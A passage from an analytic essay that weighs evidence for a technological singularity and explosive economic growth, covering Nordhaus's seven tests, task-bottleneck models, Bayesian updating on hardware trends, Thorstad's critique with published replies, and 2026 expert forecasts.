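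Hanson's preferred curve can now also be checked against actual growth. It has the industrial mode overtaking the farming mode in 2020, when world output should be growing at roughly the average of their two rates, or 5.5 per cent a year. Actual growth in the years around the pandemic was about 3 per cent, so the curve overestimated growth within twenty years, even without a new mode. Hanson's idea of distinct modes may still be right, but his estimate of an economy that doubles every two weeks depends on the 6.3-year doubling time, which has not appeared.

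### Nordhaus's seven tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) looked for signs that explosive growth was approaching, rather than extrapolating world output. His argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one thing with another when relative prices change. When a good becomes cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on it if the elasticity is above 1, and a smaller share if it is below 1.

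If computing keeps getting cheaper while labour does not, the effect on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, computing takes over a growing share of production until computers produce more computers, and the economy's growth rate rises exponentially even if hardware progress is steady. If it is below 1, spending shifts to whatever remains expensive, and further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering. Nordhaus points out that consumers still need food, however much they love their iPhones.

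Nordhaus simulated the first case with an elasticity of 1.25 and computing that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth stays unremarkable for about 70 years and then rises sharply. A forecaster who looked only at growth would have little warning, but other signs should appear earlier. He looked for these signs in American data ending between 2012 and 2014.

| What should happen before a singularity | What the data showed | Result |
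|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share on goods whose prices fall fastest | The share fell slightly | Failed |
| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 and declined slightly | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It rose by about half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Passed |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at a rising rate | The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% | Failed |
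| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Failed |
| Information capital becomes most of all capital | Its share rose but stayed small | Passed |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Failed |

The economy failed five tests and passed two. Nordhaus then extended the two favourable trends to estimate when growth might pass 20 per cent a year, his threshold for a singularity. In his simulation, that happens when capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent. The trend in capital's share gives a date of 2100, plus or minus 20 years, and the trend in information capital gives a date more than a century away. A forum post on the version he published in 2021, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, reports the same conclusion, that there will be no singularity before 2100.

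Poor measurement could hide some of the signs, especially when services are free. Nordhaus estimated that unmeasured benefits from the internet were worth about 135 billion dollars in 2015 and had added 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth since 1995. His own assumptions, that 245 million adults each gain 9 dollars an hour for half an hour a day, seem to imply three times as much, or about 400 billion dollars a year. But even an extra 0.1 percentage points a year would not make slowing productivity growth explosive.

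Later data have not changed the results much. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American business grew by about 2 per cent a year between the end of 2019 and late 2025. That was faster than from 2007 to 2019 but no faster than the average since 1947. Labour's share of business income fell to about 54 per cent in 2025, the lowest since 1947, which leaves about 46 per cent for capital. At the rate Nordhaus extrapolated, capital's share would still not reach 80 per cent until the late 2090s.

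The tests are better at detecting a gradual approach than a sudden one. In Hanson's simplest model, computers remain a small part of the economy until they are cheap enough to replace workers, and then growth jumps. An economist who applied all seven tests the year before the jump could find little. The wage test is also hard to interpret, because wages soar as the singularity approaches in Nordhaus's simulation but collapse once machines replace workers in Hanson's model. Vinge, too, expected lasting technological unemployment to be a symptom. Weak wage growth is therefore evidence against a singularity in Nordhaus's simulation, but could be an early sign of one in Hanson's model.

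### One task in ten

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) based the best-known argument against explosive growth on the problem of substitution. They treat AI as a further stage of automation, in which machines take over more and more tasks from people. If production needs every task, the tasks that are hard to improve limit growth, however good machines become at the others. Hanson similarly wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that even a spectacular improvement in one part of a complex device usually improves the whole only a little.

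Suppose making a product takes ten tasks, each costing one dollar. Machines take over nine of the tasks, and the cost of those nine halves every year. The tenth still needs a person and costs a dollar. The table shows how much a fixed budget can produce.

| Years since automation began | Cost of the nine automated tasks | Output compared with the start | Growth in the latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
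| 1 | $4.50 | 1.8 times | 82% |
| 3 | $1.13 | 4.7 times | 53% |
| 5 | $0.28 | 7.8 times | 22% |
| 8 | $0.04 | 9.7 times | 3.4% |
| 10 | $0.01 | 9.9 times | 0.9% |

Growth is explosive for about four years. It then fades, although the machines are improving as fast as before, because almost all the money now goes on the tenth task. Output can never exceed ten times its starting level unless that task gets cheaper too. Still, a tenfold increase would take 78 years at 3 per cent a year, so people who lived through the decade in the table might well call it a singularity.

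The ceiling exists because the example allows no substitution between tasks. In Hanson's growth model, people can make up for expensive inputs by using more of the cheap ones. With the same degree of substitution, output in the example would grow by 87 per cent every year and reach 512 times its starting level after ten years. Nordhaus's consumer data from 1929 to 2012 suggest that substitution is weaker than in Hanson's model, which favours the bottleneck argument, but the data from 1990 onward slightly favour the opposite conclusion. The data also describe what people buy, so they are only indirect evidence about how machines could replace workers.

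The last task can also be automated. If machines automate half of it, the ceiling doubles to 20 times the starting level. Aghion and colleagues show that the economy can grow at a steady rate when machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks. On this view, automation may have helped sustain ordinary growth for the past two centuries, and AI might simply continue the process.

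### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson's main reply is that human labour is the bottleneck and that AI could remove that bottleneck. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asks whether world output will grow by more than 30 per cent a year before 2100. Income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for about 150 years, which suggests it will not. But world growth accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years. Davidson explains both facts with the feedback behind von Foerster's population equation. Output supported a growing population, which raised output again, until birth rates fell. If machines can do people's work, output can again produce more workers, because a company can spend its profits on more machines.

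An economy growing 30 per cent a year doubles every two to three years. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly named Open Philanthropy, describes such growth as ten years of improvements in housing, medicine and computers in one year.

In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI reviewed the arguments. They gave three reasons to expect explosive growth: a machine labour force would restore the feedback that Davidson describes, that labour force could grow very quickly, and rapid automation would raise output sharply in a short time. They also considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but did not think the evidence justified high confidence. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, calls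 both reports useful thought experiments with limited methods. It quotes the historian Ian Morris, who doubts that the world has the resources even for another century of growth at 3.5 per cent, which would make the economy about 30 times larger.

Physical resources are a more serious obstacle than a shortage of clever workers, but the amount that production needs can change. Nordhaus calculated that the energy needed for one computer operation has fallen about ten-trillionfold since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. The resources needed to produce houses and food are unlikely to fall that much. An economy could still grow explosively by making more valuable things from the same materials, provided that people want them enough.

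More recent models differ mainly in how quickly the remaining bottlenecks disappear. In 2025 the economist Pascual Restrepo modelled a world in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Output then grows with the supply of computing power, much as Finney suggested in 1998.

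Charles Jones, who co-developed the bottleneck argument, and Christopher Tonetti instead used the history of American automation to estimate how fast the change would come. Growth accelerates in their model too, but so slowly that by 2040 output is only about 4 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. Automation so far may be a poor guide if AI can learn new jobs without engineers redesigning machines for each one. But Restrepo describes where the economy ends up once computers can do everything, and a forecaster can't infer from this how long it will take to automate the last tasks.

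Besiroglu debated this with the economist Matt Clancy in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 per cent, assuming that AI automates the vast majority of what people now do. Clancy thought growth would very likely pick up, but he put the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20 per cent, with most of that chance near the lower end of the explosive range.

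## Deciding how much an acceleration should change a forecast

Besiroglu and Clancy gave such different odds despite having much the same evidence about growth. A forecast also depends on how likely the outcome seemed beforehand, and on how much more likely a new fact would be if the forecast were right than if it were wrong. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, combines these two factors and can show roughly how much ten years of accelerating hardware should add to someone's confidence in a singularity.

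### Updating on one decade

Suppose a forecaster gives a singularity a 10 per cent chance of arriving within fifty years, then sees hardware progress speed up for a decade. She thinks such a decade has an 80 per cent chance of happening if a singularity is coming and a 30 per cent chance if it is not.

She can picture 1,000 possible worlds that fit what she knew at the start. A singularity is coming in 100 of them, and 80 of those have the acceleration, as do 270 of the other 900, where none is coming. She now knows she is in one of the 350 worlds with an acceleration. A singularity is coming in 80 of them, so her forecast should rise to about 23 per cent.

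The same calculation is shorter using odds. Her starting odds are 1 to 9, and the evidence multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is 80/30, or about 2.7. The table shows how the answer depends on the inputs.

| Chance of a singularity beforehand | Chance of the acceleration if one is coming | Chance of the acceleration if none is coming | Chance of a singularity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
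| 10% | 80% | 30% | 23% |
| 1% | 80% | 30% | 3% |
| 30% | 80% | 30% | 53% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| 10% | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| 10% | 50% | 30% | 16% |

To conclude that a singularity will probably come, someone with the original likelihoods would have to start at 27 per cent or higher.

The 30 per cent figure is about right, going by Nordhaus's series, in which hardware progress sped up at one of the five changes of decade after 1945, or at two of six if we count the switch to electronic machines. The 80 per cent is more doubtful. Vinge's argument depends only on a steady doubling, and growth in Hanson's model becomes explosive with steadily improving hardware, so a singularity could easily come without an acceleration first. Lowering the 80 to 50 reduces the answer to 16 per cent.

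Measurement errors weaken the evidence further. Suppose the data show an acceleration nine times in ten when there is one, and three times in ten when there isn't. A reported acceleration then raises the forecast from 10 per cent to only 15. Moravec's doubling times changed so much with the choice of dates that a false alarm rate of three in ten doesn't seem too high.

Bayes' theorem also requires the forecast to fall if the acceleration does not appear. In the original example, 650 of the 1,000 worlds have no acceleration, and a singularity is coming in only 20 of those, so the forecast should drop to 3 per cent. Computing power per dollar in the leading AI machines has lately been doubling about every 30 months. Anyone who relied on premise 1 alone should therefore be less confident now than in 1998.

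### Why ten years are not ten observations

Counting each year of faster progress as separate evidence would change a forecast too much. If each of ten years multiplied the odds of a singularity by about 2.7, the combined multiplier would be about 18,000. A forecaster who started at 10 per cent would end at 99.95 per cent, and one who started at one chance in 10,000 would end at about 65 per cent.

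The calculation is wrong because the years are not independent. A new kind of machine or a good chip design speeds up progress for several years. Once a speed-up has begun, another fast year is likely whether or not a singularity is coming, so it is only weak evidence for one. Suppose the first fast year multiplies the odds of a singularity by 2.7. After that, the speed-up has a 95 per cent chance of lasting each further year if a singularity is coming and a 90 per cent chance if not. Each later fast year then multiplies the odds by only 1.06, and the full decade raises the forecast from 10 per cent to about a third.

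Independent evidence has to come from another source, such as a second acceleration with a different cause or measurements of what AI contributes to research.

### Choosing the trend after seeing it

Chislenko complained in 1998 that people attend most to whichever quantity is about to peak. If forecasters look at many trends and report the most impressive one, an impressive trend is not surprising. Suppose they watch population, energy use, space travel and computing, and each has a 30 per cent chance of speeding up in a decade when no singularity is coming. If the four are independent, at least one speeds up 76 per cent of the time. If a coming singularity would raise computing's chance to 80 per cent and leave the others unchanged, at least one would speed up 93 per cent of the time. Learning that some trend has accelerated therefore raises the forecast of a singularity only from 10 per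 cent to 12 per cent.

Vinge accepted the observation about attention and added that engineers do something similar, making up for slow progress in batteries with large gains in logic chips. If superhuman intelligence never came, he wrote, people would find other things to be enthusiastic about, while progress continued along limited paths. But he told Chislenko that computing was worth singling out because it might produce intelligence. He had already relied on computing in 1993, before Moravec and Bostrom reported a 12-month doubling time, so he did not pick it because of that acceleration. The original likelihood ratio is therefore fairer to him than the weaker one.

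His answer doesn't show that the trend would last. Population growth peaked soon after von Foerster's article, and clock speeds levelled off within a decade of Chislenko's remark. These are only two cases, so I wouldn't generalize from them.

Chislenko also expected people to move on to new measures, and they have. In 2026 forecasters pay more attention to METR's time horizons than to the price of computing.

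He also objected to relying on raw power. If programmers can now model the mind of a small insect, he wrote, a millionfold increase in memory and speed will give them "a lot of very fast insects" unless design methods improve too.

### Thorstad's case for waiting

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* makes the fullest case for withholding belief. He takes the hypothesis to be that the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate, and that this will cause a break in human history. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he objects to the claim about accelerating growth.

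A singularity requires growth in intelligence to be both fast and sustained. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most proponents therefore assume faster growth, often growth that diverges, and expect it to continue until machines are far more intelligent than people. Thorstad quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who discusses a machine at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

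Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt, beginning with the burden of proof. He argues that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low probability before the evidence comes in, need extraordinary evidence. Proponents must do more than show that such growth is physically possible or offer a few suggestive considerations. Until they do, he thinks low confidence is appropriate. In the 2022 working paper of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he had written "very low".

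This is the second row of the table above, where a forecaster who starts at 1 per cent ends at 3 per cent. The principle is sound, but it doesn't determine how low the starting probability should be. Thorstad's version of the hypothesis deserves a low one partly because so much would have to happen for it to be true. A claim that AI will compress ten years of progress into two requires less, so it should start higher.

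His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Machines that replaced human researchers would face the same difficulty, but they could also do more research. Growth can still diverge if research effort rises fast enough to outpace the difficulty, as the figures from Bloom and colleagues showed for chips.

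Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, and applies Aghion and colleagues' argument about hard-to-improve tasks to the parts of an algorithm. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and a delay in any of them can hold up the whole process. Bottlenecks are a strong objection to growth within days or weeks, but a weaker one to growth over a decade, because there is time to work on each of them.

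His fourth reason is physical constraints. Transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions. He cites forecasters who expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s or thought it already had. But a limit on shrinking transistors doesn't limit intelligence. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows far more efficient thinking than today's machines achieve, even if nobody knows how to build a machine that efficient.

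His last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. He invites proponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially.

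METR's time horizon is now a candidate measure. It grows eightfold a year if it doubles every four months, and about 3.6-fold a year at the slower rate measured since 2019. Both rates are exponential, though slower than the roughly 13-fold yearly growth in effective computing estimated earlier. So Thorstad seems right that performance grows more slowly than its inputs, but by this measure its growth has not been limited to linear. He could fairly reply that the length of the software tasks a model can complete is not the same as intelligence.

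### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers argues that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, he suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing helped to invent the computer while the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

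Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the proportion holds through many rounds of self-improvement. Chalmers also treats intelligence as if it were design ability, but some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have done his work. Both criticisms seem right.

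In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom models the speed at which a system's intelligence improves as "optimisation power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If optimisation power rises while recalcitrance stays low, intelligence explodes.

Thorstad finds most of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance too weak. Some describe ordinary improvements, such as better hardware or training a machine on the whole Library of Congress. These may well happen, but nothing suggests they would keep intelligence growing explosively. Others, such as the possibility of a single clever software insight, restate the hope that an explosion will occur.

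Thorstad also objects to Bostrom's use of history. Bostrom supposes that capability has doubled every 18 months with constant effort. Equal effort would have produced ever larger gains, so recalcitrance would have fallen in inverse proportion to capability. If a machine's research effort also rises in proportion to its capability, capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, since chip research needed 18 times as many people by 2014. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

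Thorstad is right that each doubling of chip density came to require more effort, but his conclusion does not follow for hardware. Bloom and colleagues measured the effort needed for each doubling, while Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for each additional unit. By the end of the period, a doubling added over a million times as many components to a chip as at the start, so the effort per added component fell by a factor of more than 100,000. In Bostrom's model, the corrected figures still produce divergence, though slightly more slowly.

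The disagreement is then about how much machines improve as researchers when their hardware improves. If machines did all the research, the same figures would give divergence if each doubling of hardware made them at least 14 per cent more productive. If each doubling instead added a fixed amount of ability, as Thorstad's chess example suggests, the percentage gain would shrink every time and eventually fall below 14 per cent, and growth would slow.

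### Published replies

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson responded to Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025) by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments behind it and faces less serious objections. They then use machine learning data to argue that strong growth is also plausible, and model the conditions for it.

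When Kirk-Giannini posted the paper on a forum, a commenter questioned its assumption that doubling the effective computing power doubles the research effort by doubling the number of automated researchers. The commenter argued that identical copies would lack the different ideas and training that each new person brings. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies could retrain and develop new ideas, and that a company that hires more people has to accept weaker candidates as it runs out of the best ones. The commenter granted that a few copies might raise output in proportion, but thought that a company staffed entirely by copies would suffer from groupthink because they would all have the same blind spots.

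Neither had data on this, and the assumption matters. The commenter also corrected the paper's range for the returns to research on one family of algorithms, which runs from 0.82 to 2.42. At returns of 1.5, near the middle of the range, a 1 per cent increase in computing would have to raise research effort by at least 0.67 per cent for growth to speed up by itself. At the bottom of the range, growth would not speed up by itself even with perfect copies.

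*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a position in between, considering the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finding it credible that self-improvement could change AI systems within a short time in ways that matter for safety. This seems the best reading of the exchange, because Thorstad's reasons are strong against growth through many orders of magnitude but much weaker against a few years of very fast progress.

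### Predicting and preparing

Someone who says that a singularity will probably come needs a probability above 50 per cent. Preparing for one can make sense at a much lower figure. It is worthwhile when

probability × loss prevented > cost of preparing

A measure that would prevent a loss twenty times its cost is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 5 per cent. The forecaster in the example should therefore have taken it already at 10 per cent, before any acceleration. The rise to 23 per cent more than doubles her forecast, but it changes her decision only about measures that would prevent losses of roughly four to ten times their cost.

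Thorstad's own examples have widely different thresholds. Some companies offer to preserve people's brains in the hope that later technology will revive them. The procedure is fatal, but a few enthusiasts might consider it while still alive. Choosing it then would require great confidence that a singularity is coming soon. Under a "windfall clause", by contrast, a company promises to share profits above some very high level. A small probability can justify this promise because it costs little unless those profits arrive.

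Bostrom made the same distinction between predicting and preparing in a postscript of March 2008. His abstract had said the paper would outline the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the century. He explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, since someone could also outline a case against. All things considered, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent, but he still thought people should take the possibility seriously.

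Thorstad argues for postponing action because early work may be wasted. Safety methods designed for the logic-based expert systems of the past might be largely useless for today's neural networks, and present methods may be no better suited to future systems. Later generations will know more, have more money and perhaps face fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty. Preparing also takes resources from other causes. He notes that belief in the singularity hypothesis helped shift charitable giving away from global health and development.

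These are good reasons to wait if the danger is distant and preparation is quick, but not if conclusive evidence would arrive too late to use. Growth curves with very different futures can stay almost identical for fifteen years, and in Moravec's model computers do less research than people until two years before the divergence. A measure that takes five years to put in place would have to begin three years before computers caught up. Waiting is therefore reasonable for measures that governments or companies could adopt within months, but risky for those that need new institutions or long research.

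### Evidence that would count for more

The most useful evidence is something that would rarely happen unless a singularity were coming. Suppose that an event has only a 50 per cent chance of occurring before a singularity but a 2 per cent chance otherwise. It would raise a forecast from 10 per cent to 74, far more than the hardware acceleration does, although it is less likely to appear even if a singularity is on its way. The following would be stronger evidence than one fast decade of hardware:

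- **A second shortening of the doubling time.** Computing power per dollar would have to speed up twice in a row, on the same kind of work and over several generations of chips.
- **Faster AI progress from constant inputs.** If progress kept accelerating for several years while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed level, outside spending could not explain it. This is a harder test than Anthropic's twofold acceleration, which a loop too weak to sustain itself could pass.
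- **Returns to software research clearly above 1.** Present estimates fall on both sides of that line. A narrower range would need better data from AI companies on what they spend on research and what they get for it.
- **Shorter rounds of improvement.** *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that when growth comes in separate rounds, it reaches infinity only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to an infinite amount. If every round takes six months, no gain per round is large enough. Rounds that kept getting shorter, without smaller gains, would be a warning sign.
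- **A change in the wider economy.** Rising productivity growth across many industries would show that the remaining bottlenecks were giving way.

Rounds of a fixed length would rule out a mathematical singularity but not a technological one, which doesn't require infinite growth.

### Vinge's symptoms in 2026

In 1998, Vinge named three symptoms that do not depend on hardware prices. One was the spread of biological styles of software. He thought people would accept such unpredictable methods even where lives were at stake, because they would be more reliable for very large systems and people had long trusted their lives to animals. This symptom has appeared, since the most capable AI systems are trained neural networks, although much of what they produce is conventional code and the two styles are now used together. It is good evidence against Murphy's Counterpoint, under which large software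 projects keep failing, but trained networks could become very useful and then level off.

Another symptom was an end to crippling shortages of scientists, engineers and other skilled people at the most effective research organisations. This is at most beginning to appear. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work, and the company used its own models to make the ratings. Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on two research questions from unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Leading AI companies have also been doubling or tripling their staff each year, which suggests that they still need skilled people.

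Vinge's remaining symptom was lasting technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving between sectors. It has not appeared in general, though there are signs of trouble for young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below that of their peers. The gap could be a temporary adjustment, or it could fit Vinge's symptom if companies are cutting back on junior hiring first. A few more years of data should help show which.

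### Current expert forecasts

Experts have taken fast self-improvement more seriously than Thorstad does. His working paper reports a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median answer was a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machines. More than half gave a weaker form of the intelligence explosion argument a greater than 40 per cent chance of being correct.

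*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of an expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Multiplying the experts' answers gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Under the survey's demanding definition, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

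Forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032, using different criteria from the institute's.

A September 2026 paper on the intelligence explosion puts fast progress earlier. It has more than twenty contributors, including neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), the paper mentions tentative extrapolations in which, by the middle of 2028, AI could automate research projects that take months. Pachocki and Clark know their companies' unpublished results, which is a reason to listen to them, but those companies gain from high expectations of AI. Automating such projects would fall well short of the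 institute's definition, so someone could accept both the 2028 extrapolation and a median date near 2050.
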